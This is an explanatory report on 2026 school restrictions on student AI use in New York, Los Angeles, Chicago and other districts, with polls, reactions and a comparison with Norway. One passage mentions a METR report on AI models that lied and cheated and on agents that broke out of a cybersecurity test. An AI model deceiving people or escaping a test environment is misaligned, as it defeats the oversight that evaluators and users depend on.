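District filters don't reach devices that the district doesn't manage. Many educators said there was no way to stop students from using ChatGPT on their own devices, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025). Los Angeles can block AI on a personal laptop while a student is signed in to her district profile, but she can sign out. Phone bans in both districts should make it harder for students to use AI on their own devices during the school day, but not in the evening.

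AI companies set their own age limits. In August 2025, OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT and required those under 18 to have a parent's permission, while Anthropic limited Claude to adults. Under those rules, most of the children covered by New York's ban were already too young to use ChatGPT at home. But these terms of service are easy to break if a company relies on users to give their real age.

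Many children also come across AI without looking for a chatbot. About three-quarters of American teenagers and preteens use or interact with AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by LA School Report. That figure would include a nine-year-old who reads a summary about her favourite singer, so it doesn't show how many children use chatbots for schoolwork. It also can't show whether richer children use AI more than poorer ones, because it combines all families.

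Districts can't control AI use at home, which matters mainly because of homework, where the ALEKS study suggests much of the harm may occur. Teachers can't reliably tell from a finished assignment whether AI wrote it.

### Does a ban widen inequality?

The 2026 block in Los Angeles is hardest on students who depend on district devices, as Alberto Carvalho said of such blocks in 2023. The filter works at home as well as at school, so a teenager whose only computer is a district Chromebook can never use AI on it, while a classmate with her own laptop can use any AI tool she likes.

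Suppose Daniel has only the Chromebook, Maya has her own laptop, and both have to write a history essay at home. Whether this puts Daniel at a disadvantage depends on how Maya uses AI.

| How Maya uses AI | Her essay | What she probably learns |
|---|---|---|
| It explains the causes of the war, and she writes the essay | Probably better | Possibly more than Daniel |
| It writes the essay, and she hands it in | Probably better | Probably less than Daniel |

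Maya may get a higher mark even if Daniel learns more, so the block could widen the gap in grades. The teacher could narrow that gap without changing the rules on AI by having students write the essay in class. If Daniel has a phone that runs ChatGPT, the block makes less difference than the example suggests.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that unequal access to something harmful is no reason to give it to everyone. Nick Melvoin made a similar argument about screen time, saying he thought poorer students already had too much of it at home. The Turkish trial gives this reply some support. The plain chatbot harmed students in that trial, and giving Daniel the same unsupervised access as Maya might only spread that harm.

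The reply is less convincing about guidance. Maya's parents may be able to show her how to check an answer or use a chatbot to test herself, while Daniel may have nobody at home who can. He could learn this at school, but a district that blocks AI completely makes it harder to teach. In the successful trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, both poor countries, students at ordinary schools used AI with this kind of supervision.

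Students' access to AI may also vary between districts. Axios noted that districts with more resources can experiment with new tools. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who founded a project to develop national guidelines for teaching about AI, said schools that were "already stressed" wanted to ban ChatGPT because they didn't know how to cope with it. If he is right, bans could leave students in struggling schools without the AI lessons that students elsewhere get.

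The inequality argument is therefore much stronger against Los Angeles's block for teenagers than against New York's ban for young children. New York's policy doesn't deprive a six-year-old of any well-tested tool, and high school students there must take AI literacy lessons. In Los Angeles, a sixteen-year-old without a computer of her own has lost the supervised access the district allowed last year, while classmates with laptops at home can still use AI unsupervised.

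## How were the decisions received?

Parents who had campaigned for limits on AI welcomed both decisions, although many in New York wanted a longer ban that also covered high schools. Most of the criticism came from organisations that promote technology in schools and from people who think students need practice with AI before they start work. National polls suggest that most parents would support a pause, but that most also support some use of AI in class.

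### Supporters

At the Los Angeles committee meeting on 2 September, Bridie Lee of Schools Beyond Screens put aside her prepared statement and said the district had "made history again", Blume reported. She added that perhaps the group's work was done. Ten weeks later, its members returned to the committee to complain about Google's AI summaries.

Lila Byock, who founded the group, said the two decisions showed that people could "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence", according to K-12 Dive.

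The New York City Mayor's Office included praise from twelve other elected officials in its press release. The city chose the quotes, so their agreement is unsurprising, but the officials gave different reasons for supporting the policy. State Senator Robert Jackson argued that children develop their minds by struggling with a question, and lose that chance if a machine answers it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes said technology companies had made big promises to schools with little evidence.

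Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon was worried about safety and cited a recent METR report on OpenAI models that lied and cheated. METR tests AI models, and she was apparently referring to its investigation of AI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test. That investigation has little direct bearing on a reading tutor for seven-year-olds.

Council Member Lincoln Restler said at the press conference that dozens of parents had complained to him the previous year about their children learning to read by talking to AI programs. He said that the teachers and the principal didn't want the programs either, but that a small group within the education department was pushing them.

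### Calls for a stricter policy

The AI Moratorium Coalition, which had wanted a two-year pause for every grade, was relieved that the city was dropping the reading tutor Amira, disabling Gemini and banning companion chatbots. But it called the high school pilots "dangerous". According to K-12 Dive, the coalition objected that the city had given no clear product evaluations or learning objectives and no way for families to opt in or out.

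Mamdani had said that morning that the pilots would have "defined learning goals", but didn't specify them. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Council Member Carmen De La Rosa, who each chair a technology committee, also complained that the city had set no criteria for judging the pilots. They asked Samuels to postpone the pilots, according to BK Reader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC’s New AI Ban in Schools*. Their criticism was fair, since the district was still working on its evaluation plan in late October, although the pilots had not started by early October.

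Kelly Clancy, whose parents' group belongs to the coalition, was also disappointed by the screen-time rules. She correctly pointed out that children after second grade would have "only easily ignored recommendations" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). But she also said that the guidance did not significantly change conditions for children in the city's schools, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's relief about Amira and Gemini.

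Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem, said members of the coalition were "overall very pleased" with the policy. But Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who is also in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers needed more protection because they are vulnerable and even adults use chatbots as free therapy. The city already bans companion chatbots in high schools and keeps ChatGPT and Claude out of the pilots, so this danger is probably greater on teenagers' own phones, which a school AI policy can't control.

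The coalition also wanted tighter limits on staff use of AI and clear measures for judging tools.

Keri Rodrigues, the president of the National Parents Union, objected to how the city had made the decision. She called it "a political mess" and said officials had promised parents a voice, then handed them a finished policy. Council Member Rita Joseph, however, had told parents that the government had listened to them. Many parents responded to the March draft, and the city changed direction afterwards, but it apparently never asked them to comment on the ban itself.

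### Critics of the bans

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former teacher and principal in New York, heads Digital Promise, a nonprofit that focuses on technology and equity in education. Before all the details were clear, he told Klein that the city's policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI. He thought schools should instead train adults to guide students' use of AI, and he worried that a ban would hurt poorer children most.

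Brizard also doubted that a ban could work. He compared removing AI from school software to removing added sugar from food, because both are everywhere. But some companies have since switched off AI features for New York, so a district can remove at least some of the AI.

He also thought New York's policy went against an August letter in which the US Department of Education told schools not to treat classroom technology like recreational technology. However, in the same letter, the department left decisions about screen time and devices to states and districts.

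Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity, called the policy well-intentioned but opposed "a blanket one-year AI ban without exceptions". The policy covers only generative AI and has exceptions for assistive technology and for students learning English. But it makes no exception for a teacher who wants to try a promising AI tutor with an ordinary seventh-grade class.

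Other critics focused on the quality of use. Jing Lei, who studies education technology at Syracuse University, said banning technology for young children cuts them off from meaningful opportunities to learn. For older students, she argued, even 20 minutes can be too long if it isn't designed to support learning. Her comments to the Los Angeles Times appear in Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026).

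Erin Mote runs InnovateEDU, the nonprofit that joined New York in its AI Policy Lab in 2023. She opposed time limits but was hopeful that the pause could give the city time to find out whether particular tools help students. She liked the high school pilots for this reason, while the coalition thought the pilots treated students as "unpaid beta testers".

### Preparing students for work

Supporters of AI education told Gould that the ban would deprive children of skills they will need after they graduate. They argued that school is the best place to learn to use AI because teachers can supervise and support students.

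Mamdani and Samuels accept much of this argument for teenagers and gave it as a reason for the high school pilots. Clancy doesn't accept it even for teenagers. She called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry and said they would hand teachers' work to AI without preparing students for the future.

Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York high school, had said in May that she tells her students they will never learn to think critically if they rely on AI to do it for them, and then they won't be ready for a world in which AI replaces routine jobs. But she also thinks schools need to teach students how to use AI, according to Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*.

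The argument about work is weak for young children. A student in second grade this year will finish high school in 2037. ChatGPT is four years old, so the AI she uses in her first job will probably be very different from anything her school could give her now. Learning to read and reason well should help her with whatever replaces it, and she would miss only one year of practice.

A twelfth-grader in Los Angeles has more to lose, because she may start work or college next year. The district has not announced AI lessons to replace the supervised practice she could have had. Still, neither side seems to have cited research on whether students who use AI at school do better at work later.

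Fortune linked the criticism of New York's ban to an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives, including the heads of Microsoft, Adobe, Dell, AMD and IBM, called for every US high school to require computer science and AI education. The letter predates the ban and is about high schools, so it doesn't directly conflict with a moratorium that ends at eighth grade. New York requires 90 minutes of AI lessons a year in high school, which is probably much less than the executives had in mind. Several of them run companies that sell AI products.

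Fortune described hedge fund manager Bill Ackman as the most visible opponent of the pause, though it quoted only his general arguments for AI in schools. Ackman promotes Alpha School, a private school network where students use AI tutoring software for two hours a day and attend workshops the rest of the time.

Alpha says its students rank in the top 1% to 2% nationally, but it doesn't have to report results to the state. Its New York campus charges almost $65,000 a year, and families who can pay that are unusual in many ways, so even excellent scores would not show that the software was responsible.

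Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, had a mixed response. Its president, Julie Samuels, praised the mayor and chancellor for listening to all sides, supported strong safeguards, and was encouraged that high school students would have access to AI tools for career preparation. But she wanted the city to expand this access "beyond one hour per week". The published policy sets no weekly limit for career courses, and the limit Mamdani gave for the pilots was 45 minutes, so it's unclear where her figure came from.

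The large AI companies said little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have made public statements about either decision in September.

### The teachers' unions

Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York's United Federation of Teachers, supported the limits on individual screen time but said in the union's statement that the AI rules left many questions unanswered, especially how the city would demand safeguards in the products it buys. He wanted the city to "start at the source" instead of leaving teachers to work out afterwards whether their software broke the rules.

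Samuels said in an interview with the public radio station WNYC that companies must tell the city when an update adds AI to their products. But if a company doesn't, a teacher may still be the first person to notice the change.

The UFT was not at the mayor's announcement. When a reporter asked why, Mamdani replied that Randi Weingarten had issued a statement of support that morning. Weingarten leads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union to which the UFT belongs. Her proposals in May were narrower than New York's policy. She proposed banning student-facing AI only in elementary school and companion chatbots only for those under 16. She would have let secondary students use AI tools under a teacher's supervision.

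The AFT's work with AI companies complicates Weingarten's position. In 2025, the union joined Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to create the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million project to train 400,000 teachers. Its first training session took place at the UFT's headquarters in March 2026, according to Education Week.

Weingarten's support for the ban is consistent with the partnership, because the academy trains teachers and New York still lets them use AI. But she has complained about the technology industry's "overwhelming influence" on lawmakers, and she wants the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI companies. She told reporters in May that the academy's partners had kept their promise not to influence its curriculum. She said they had been slower to accept its standards for safety, privacy and data security because they would have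 to change their products.

Mary Vaccaro, a UFT officer, said in October that neither teachers nor high school students had received enough training in AI, and asked the city to develop courses for older students. Her position is close to what the AI education groups want, even though her union and Weingarten support restrictions for younger children.

United Teachers Los Angeles does not seem to have taken a public position on the Los Angeles district's block. The district did not stop teachers from using AI, so the union had less reason to object.

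### Students

Some New York students think the ban is too weak because it doesn't apply to their teachers, according to *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026). Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old member of the AI Moratorium Coalition, returned to school in September and found a large AI-generated poster of the school's mascot, a hawk. Hayes pinned up a note inviting other students to sign if they objected, and many did. The school eventually took the poster down.

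Sika Agbkou, 16, said one of her computer science teachers used AI to write the questions students answer at the end of a lesson. She thought this was hypocritical, since students couldn't use AI in the same class. The education department replied that staff may use AI for planning and operational tasks.

Different rules for teachers and students make sense because a teacher who already understands a topic can check an AI-written question, while a student who is still learning it may not be able to. But this depends on teachers checking. Another student, Yelani Joseph, said that AI-generated slides in health lessons on pregnancy and periods had captions that were "genuine gibberish". City policy makes staff responsible for the accuracy and quality of AI material, so a teacher who shows slides like these is probably breaking the rules.

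These students are campaigners, and Agbkou told Gould that her classmates were more like "a 50/50 split" between those happy to avoid work and those concerned. At Stuyvesant High School, student journalists Kumar, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *NYC Releases Its First Ever Comprehensive AI Guidelines*, interviewed a sophomore who mostly used AI to study for tests but still thought it was "great" that schools were restricting it, because she believed AI weakened critical thinking. In Los Angeles, students and education experts had mixed reactions to the block, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

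National surveys found more enthusiasm, but they predate the bans. In November 2025, a survey for Common Sense Media asked 1,100 young people aged 12 to 17 about using AI for school assignments. Of those surveyed, 52% called it innovative and said it should be encouraged, while 34% called it unethical (Klein, 2026, *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments*). Their views may have changed since. Gallup reported in April 2026 that young people were becoming angrier about AI and less excited and hopeful about it.

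### Opinion polls

Whether parents seem to favour restrictions depends heavily on the question they are asked. The table compares results from Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, Beecher Local's *Parents value life skills, support for school choice* (2026), National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* and Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools*.

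| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | 2,000 parents of school-age children, July 2026 | A policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" | 75% support, 25% oppose |
| Beecher Local | About 1,300 school parents each month, March to May 2026 | The use of AI in classrooms | 60% support |
| National School Choice Awareness Foundation | 2,053 parents of school-age children, July 2026 | AI in schools | Most support it, depending on the use |
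| Change Research | 2,006 registered voters, July 2026 | Different uses of AI in schools | 12% to 63% support, depending on the use |

The first result is the closest to a poll on New York's policy. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has a programme on technology and families, found similar support among Republicans and Democrats. Even among parents of high school students, 72% supported a pause. But the question was about pausing the "introduction" of AI, and a parent could support that without wanting a school to remove tools it already uses. The results also add up to 100%, so parents apparently couldn't choose "unsure".

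The 60% who supported AI in classrooms might have been thinking of a teacher planning lessons, a sixteen-year-old learning to program or a six-year-old talking to a chatbot. Support for the first two is weak evidence of what people think of New York's ban, which allows both in some form.

Many parents probably support both a pause and the use of AI in class. If the 75% and 60% figures came from the same group of parents, at least 35% would have to hold both views. That is reasonable for someone who wants schools to use AI eventually but to set rules first.

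Other surveys support this reading. The National Parents Union polled 1,527 public school parents for *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026) and reported that they wanted both strong safety rules and good AI teaching. Education Week described similar views among 2,290 mothers surveyed in late 2025, who worried about schools' emphasis on technology but thought their children needed to learn AI for their careers.

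Polls of teachers measure support for restrictions less directly. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios, 54% of teachers said AI made it harder for students to build critical thinking skills, and 57% said it made it harder to tell what students knew. These answers show why teachers might welcome limits, but not how many would support a ban. The parent and voter surveys were all national and took place before September, so they can't show how families in New York or Los Angeles feel about the rules now.

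### Press coverage and common errors

National news outlets mostly reported the decisions as part of a wider backlash against technology in schools. Axios described "sweeping AI bans" in the two districts, and Sequeira wrote that they had banned most student use of AI in classrooms. Both descriptions are fair, but because they group the districts together, readers could easily miss that New York allows some AI in high schools while Los Angeles does not.

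Small differences in wording changed which grades New York's ban seemed to cover. The headlines from ABC News (*New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school*, 2026), Fox Business (*Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*) and Scripps News (*New York schools to ban AI*, 2026) were all accurate, but the Scripps summary referred to students "below the 8th grade", which leaves out eighth-graders.

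TechSpot's *New York City bans generative AI for elementary and middle school students* (2026) explained that the ban was neither permanent nor statewide. The table corrects these two misconceptions and other common errors.

| Error | Correction |
|---|---|
| The districts have totally banned AI | Teachers in both districts may still use it, and New York allows some student use in high school |
| New York's ban covers only primary schools | It runs from 2-K through eighth grade, when students are 13 or 14 |
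| New York has banned every kind of AI for younger students | The ban covers generative AI, so a maths program that only picks ready-made problems is still allowed |
| New York has banned all devices through second grade | Teachers may still use a device with a class or small group, but children can't work on their own |
| The New York ban is permanent or statewide | It covers the city's public schools for the 2026-27 school year |
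| Los Angeles has stopped its students from using AI anywhere | The block covers district devices and accounts, not a student's own account on her own laptop |
| Los Angeles acted two days after New York | Officials revealed the block on the same day as New York's announcement, and it was already working |

The Institute for Family Studies made the last of these errors in the article that presented its poll.

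## Are other US school districts following?

By 5 December 2026, at least two other districts had cut off students' access to generative AI since the New York and Los Angeles announcements. In Frederick County, in the Washington, DC, area, the school board voted in October to ban it, and Chicago had blocked it on student accounts by mid-November. The number is probably higher, because small districts' decisions rarely make national news.

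The table separates rules in force from campaigns. It also includes Denver's earlier block of ChatGPT, which is easy to mistake for a ban on AI.

| District | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick County | October 2026 | Student use of AI from pre-kindergarten through twelfth grade | Adopted by the school board |
| Chicago | By 11 November 2026 | Generative AI on student accounts | In force, with a policy still being drafted |
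| Chicago | Summer 2026 | A three-year ban for students and staff | Candidates' pledge, not adopted |
| Baltimore City | 1 December 2026 | AI in schools | Campaign by parents and teachers |
| Denver | January 2026 | ChatGPT for students, but not Gemini | Announced before September |

Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT by 8 September, according to Sequeira. New York and Los Angeles had announced their restrictions only six days earlier, so many of the smaller districts had probably acted first.

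### Frederick County's reversal

Frederick County began the school year by letting middle and high school students use Google's Gemini if their teacher agreed. It blocked other AI platforms on school devices. Within weeks, the school board voted 6-1 to bar students in every grade from using AI, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026). The board had first considered banning it only for younger students.

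One member was frustrated that Gemini had arrived without warning to parents. Members also worried about bullying, inappropriate AI-generated images of students and bad mental health advice. Another complaint was that teachers couldn't turn Gemini off on students' devices.

Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum and instruction, said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards. Meeting those standards doesn't show that a tool helps students learn, and neither does passing New York's software review.

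Frederick's ban covers more grades than New York's, but it allows lessons about AI and use by students with disabilities who need it. An eleventh-grade class learning how chatbots work could presumably still look for mistakes in a chatbot's answer. Los Angeles has announced no such exception. Many Frederick parents supported the ban because they saw AI as a crutch, while others feared the ban would leave students less prepared for college.

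### Chicago's block

Chicago was already limiting student access to generative AI before New York and Los Angeles acted. Chicago Public Schools' web page *Student Access to Generative AI*, online by mid-August, said students "do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school". The district said Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to build safeguards that met its expectations. It also promised that parents would be able to opt their children out, which suggests it expected to allow some access later.

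Cassie Creswell, who runs the parent group Illinois Families for Public Schools, said Chicago Public Schools was about to put a chatbot on every high school student's Chromebook. A district spokesperson called the group's claims "inaccurate and highly misleading", according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026). Six days later, Eng (2026) reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* that the district had dropped a plan to introduce Gemini. The denial is hard to reconcile with that report unless the district had already dropped the plan when the spokesperson made it.

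| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By mid-August | Chicago's website states that students have no direct access to generative AI at school |
| 24 August | News emerges that the district has dropped its Gemini plan for the year |
| 1 September | 23 school board candidates have signed a pledge for a three-year ban |
| 2 September | New York announces its ban, and Los Angeles officials reveal theirs |
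| 3 November | Google announces its new rules on search, and Chicago elects a school board |
| By 11 November | Chicago has blocked students' access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| 3 December | Officials promise to remove AI summaries from Google Search |

The November block therefore seems to have enforced a position the district already held. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reports that the block covers student accounts, so it should not stop students from using personal accounts on their own phones.

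The block also left it unclear whether younger children in Chicago can still use Amira, an AI reading tutor. The district kept Amira in August, when students in many of its elementary schools were using it, and a spokesperson described it as an evidence-based supplement to teaching. New York has since dropped Amira. If Chicago still allows it, first-graders there can read aloud to an AI tutor, which first-graders in New York can't do.

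Google's announcement gave Chicago the same problem as Los Angeles. The Chicago district said it was looking for its own way to suppress the AI summaries and would consider other search engines if it couldn't find one, according to *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* (Seminera, 2026). On 11 November, students, parents and some Chicago school board members protested outside Google's office in the city. Protesters also gathered in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

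Three weeks later, Chief Information Officer Ed Wagner told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then remove the summaries across the district. He said the district had also begun talking to other search providers, which he didn't name. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reported no news about a moratorium.

The same meeting showed that Chicago was far from having a screen-time policy. Jennifer Toure, a parent, said she only found out that her young children had watched television or done an online lesson at school when they happened to mention it. She wanted to be told so that she could decide how much screen time to allow them afterwards. Superintendent Macquline King replied that the district would have to work out with its unions how to tell parents.

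### The Chicago pledge

Illinois Families for Public Schools wrote its pledge for the city's first elections for all 21 school board seats. Candidates who signed promised to pursue four main measures:

- a three-year moratorium on generative AI;
- no individual device use before third grade, and limits on screen time in later grades;
- a chief privacy officer for the district;
- a ban on collecting biometric data, such as the voice recordings that reading software makes, except where disability law requires it.

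By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. Koumpilova (2026) writes in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* that the proposed ban, unlike the New York and Los Angeles restrictions, would apply to teachers as well as students.

Creswell argued that AI's risks currently outweigh its benefits and that children can learn everything they need with little technology. The pledge cites the Brookings report for the first claim, but the report's conclusion was about risks and benefits for children, so it is weak support for banning teachers from using AI.

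Some candidates and district officials thought the pledge went too far because it would deny educators useful tools and make it harder to teach students to use AI thoughtfully. Victor Henderson, a candidate for board president, refused to sign. He wanted the district to move carefully and protect children "while preparing them for the world they are entering".

Henderson lost. Jessica Biggs, who won the presidency, had signed the pledge, as had Che "Rhymefest" Smith, who kept his seat. But the election did not clearly produce the 11 votes needed for a majority in favor of the pledge. Most of the candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union had signed, but the union's close allies won only eight or nine seats, according to early results in *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026). If all of those allies had signed, they would have 10 or 11 votes together with Biggs and Smith.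 The total could be lower, because some union-backed candidates did not sign, or higher, if other winners did.

A signature also doesn't show how much a member cares about the issue. Biggs campaigned on the district's finances and on early reading and maths, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026). Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) noted that most of the presumed winners had support from groups that favour school choice and oppose the union's influence, and that these winners may be more cautious about spending. The district was preparing to lay off staff in early December, so paying for a chief privacy officer would be difficult.

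The new board takes office in January. Administrators are drafting a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, and plan to bring it to the board. The members will probably have to choose then among the three-year ban, a more limited policy and the current block.

### Baltimore's campaign

In Baltimore City, parents and teachers are campaigning as Schools Beyond Screens, the group that began in Los Angeles. Lora (2026), in *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*, reported on 1 December that they hoped to change the city's technology policy. Lee Krempel, a teacher featured in the report, has his twelfth-grade English students do many assignments with pen and paper and teaches them about research on relying too much on AI. He can do that without a new district rule, but the district would need one to stop schools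 from buying AI software or to block it on students' devices.

### Districts that supply chatbots

Districts often block ChatGPT to steer students to another chatbot. Denver blocked it for its 89,000 students but let them use Gemini through their school accounts. In January 2026, the district's chief information officer wrote to families, encouraging students and staff to explore AI through Gemini, the tool the district had approved (Charles, 2026).

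Deputy Superintendent Tony Smith told Westword that Gemini worked better with the district's monitoring system and data privacy rules. The district also used MagicSchool, an AI product made for schools. Monitoring and privacy are reasons to choose Gemini over ChatGPT, but they don't show that students learn more with either, and a student can copy an essay from both equally easily.

Miami-Dade was also offering Gemini to high school students before September. Utah has gone further by arranging statewide access. Gemini would be available to about 680,000 students and 28,000 educators from the 2026-27 school year, the Utah State Board of Education announced in *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*. The board said the tools would help personalise teaching and prepare students for work. Each district can decide whether to use them, so some of the 680,000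 students may not get access.

Some schools have kept Gemini turned off without adopting a ban. Plymouth High School in Ohio did so because its teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it", principal Michael Martin told Education Week. He had learned from a news story that Google was opening Gemini to students of all ages. His reason differs from that of the campaigners in Chicago because training could solve his problem without any change to Gemini.

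### State laws

States have done more to limit screens than to ban AI. Education Week counted at least 17 states acting on classroom screens by April 2026. By early September, seven states had enacted laws on school-issued devices and digital tools in the latest legislative session, according to EdWeek Market Brief figures cited in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026). The seven included both Republican and Democratic states.

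Utah's new law, passed by a Republican legislature, substantially limits screen time, particularly in the early elementary grades. It also bars schools from using AI to grade students' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning. New York City, which has a democratic socialist mayor, has similar rules for staff.

The law and the state's Gemini offer can coexist because the law restricts other uses of AI. A Utah high school could let a student ask Gemini for help with an essay, but her teacher could not have AI grade it. In the early grades, though, the screen limits may leave little time for a chatbot even if a district wants one.

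Other states have left the main choice to districts:

- Ohio now requires every district to have a policy on when teachers and students may use AI. The requirement took effect this summer, and it allows a district to be permissive or strict.
- Illinois published a 400-page guide in July that stresses human relationships and local decisions. It isn't binding, and it doesn't call for a moratorium.

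Robert Carroll's bill to keep AI out of New York State's classrooms before ninth grade would go much further, but it hasn't left committee. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, told Axios that several states were considering strong legal limits on school technology. Most legislatures begin their sessions in January, so the effect of the New York and Los Angeles decisions on state law should be clearer by spring.

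### The federal position

In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI throughout school education, including training for teachers. But in May 2026, his administration's Office of the Surgeon General recommended that schools limit students' screen time to improve their concentration, learning and health.

The Education Department's August letter distinguished classroom technology from consumer technology but left device limits to be decided locally, K-12 Dive reported. Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, has urged schools to ask whether a tool has "educational value" instead of counting only the minutes students spend on it.

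Baesler's advice resembles Richard Culatta's objection to the Los Angeles time limits, and schools would find it just as hard to apply. Federal help with this seems limited. In June, educational technology experts told senators that districts lacked the federal resources they needed to adopt AI well, according to *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026).

These federal statements don't appear to forbid districts from banning student AI use. Superintendents can cite the Surgeon General's office and the line about local decisions to support a ban, or the executive order to support using chatbots.

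### Copying or common causes

Some educational technology experts feared in September that the two largest districts would lead others to ban student AI use. New York City's past decisions on AI have drawn attention from other districts, and several cities blocked ChatGPT soon after New York and Los Angeles did in the winter of 2022-23.

The clearest copying this time has been among campaigners. Two days after the announcements, Illinois Families for Public Schools, the group behind the Chicago pledge, published *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* (2026), whose title continues, "what about Chicago?" In Baltimore, campaigners adopted the Los Angeles group's name and cause. An example from a larger city helps such groups because officials can no longer say a ban is unrealistic.

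Officials have also copied Los Angeles, at least on technical matters. Los Angeles removed Google's AI summaries in November, and Chicago promised in December to do the same. Chicago had said it wanted to suppress the summaries even before Los Angeles removed them, so Los Angeles mainly showed that it could be done.

The dates suggest that other districts and states were not mainly copying New York and Los Angeles. Half of Chicago's candidates had signed the pledge and the district had dropped its Gemini plan before New York announced anything. Denver's block came eight months earlier. The seven state laws also predate both decisions, and legislators were responding to the same complaints about screens that led to the Los Angeles limits.

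Google gave many districts a reason to act at about the same time. In August, it switched on Gemini by default for many student accounts. Common Sense Media criticised Google for leaving administrators to notice the change themselves. Frederick's board was reacting to Gemini's arrival in its schools. Google's November ultimatum then forced districts that had never debated a ban to decide whether to accept AI in students' search results.

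Some districts have also moved away from devices for financial reasons. North Carolina's schools spent $448 million in federal pandemic funds on computers and other equipment, then struggled to replace them when the money ran out, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, the superintendent of Wake County, the state's largest district, said the district needed to move away from giving every student a laptop. Burke County, also in North Carolina, has tried to reduce laptop use for educational reasons.

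New York and Los Angeles therefore probably sped up a change already under way. Parents across the country are concerned, but a quarter of parents in the Institute for Family Studies poll opposed a pause, so Nicki Petrossi, a co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, exaggerated when she told Axios that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned".

Bans in districts without a strong local campaign or a recent Gemini rollout would be better evidence of the two cities' influence. The next annual CoSN survey could show whether bans have spread beyond the 1% of districts that reported one in early 2026. It would not count restrictions like Denver's, which block ChatGPT but give students another chatbot.

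## How do Norway's and Croatia's policies compare?

In June 2026, more than two months before New York's announcement, Norway's government said that children in grades 1 to 7 should generally not use AI at school. Croatia has offered some students an optional course about AI since 2024, starting at about age 11. The two policies are compatible, because Norway's limits students' use of AI tools, while Croatia's mainly teaches them how AI works and what its risks are. Denmark has recommended doing both since November.

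### Norway's recommendations

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced the policy on 19 June at his half-yearly press conference. The government asked its Directorate for Education and Training (Utdanningsdirektoratet) to send schools national recommendations in time for the new school year in late August. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* lists what the government wanted in them:

- In grades 1 to 7 (ages 6 to 13), students should generally have no access to AI.
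- In grades 8 to 10 (up to age 16), students can use AI gradually and cautiously, but only once their teachers know enough about it to train them.
- In upper secondary school, students should learn to use AI appropriately, to prepare for further study and work.

Students who need AI-based tools "for various reasons" can keep them. This exception sounds broader than New York's, which covers only assistive technology in a student's IEP or 504 plan. Education Minister Kari Nessa Nordtun also asked the directorate to consider where good AI tools might help, for example in language teaching.

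The list refers to AI in general, but when Nordtun repeated the policy in August, Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) described it as covering generative AI. It is therefore unclear whether Norwegian fourth-graders may use a maths program that only selects from existing problems, as fourth-graders in New York can.

### Advice or law

Norway's government asked for recommendations, and it did not announce a law or a penalty for schools that ignore them. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) gives the impression of a binding rule, and many English-language reports followed it.

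On the same morning, the directorate emailed schools and municipalities about a binding change to the national curriculum. From 1 August, teachers in grades 1 to 4 must be especially cautious with digital devices and must not let them dominate lessons, according to Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026). *Kunstig intelligens i skolen*, a report for the directorate by Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026), noted that month that the curriculum did not explicitly mention AI. A municipality that let its fifth-graders use Microsoft Copilot would therefore go against national advice but apparently not break a rule.

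Some politicians had wanted more than advice. In May, parliament's education committee unanimously called for clear guidelines adapted to students' ages. Members from two left-wing parties also backed a call by a teachers' union, Norsk Lektorlag, for national authorities to set concrete requirements, with money and training to support them. According to Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)* (2026), three other parties complained that some municipalities banned AI completely, others tried to make room for it, and many left the decision to each teacher.

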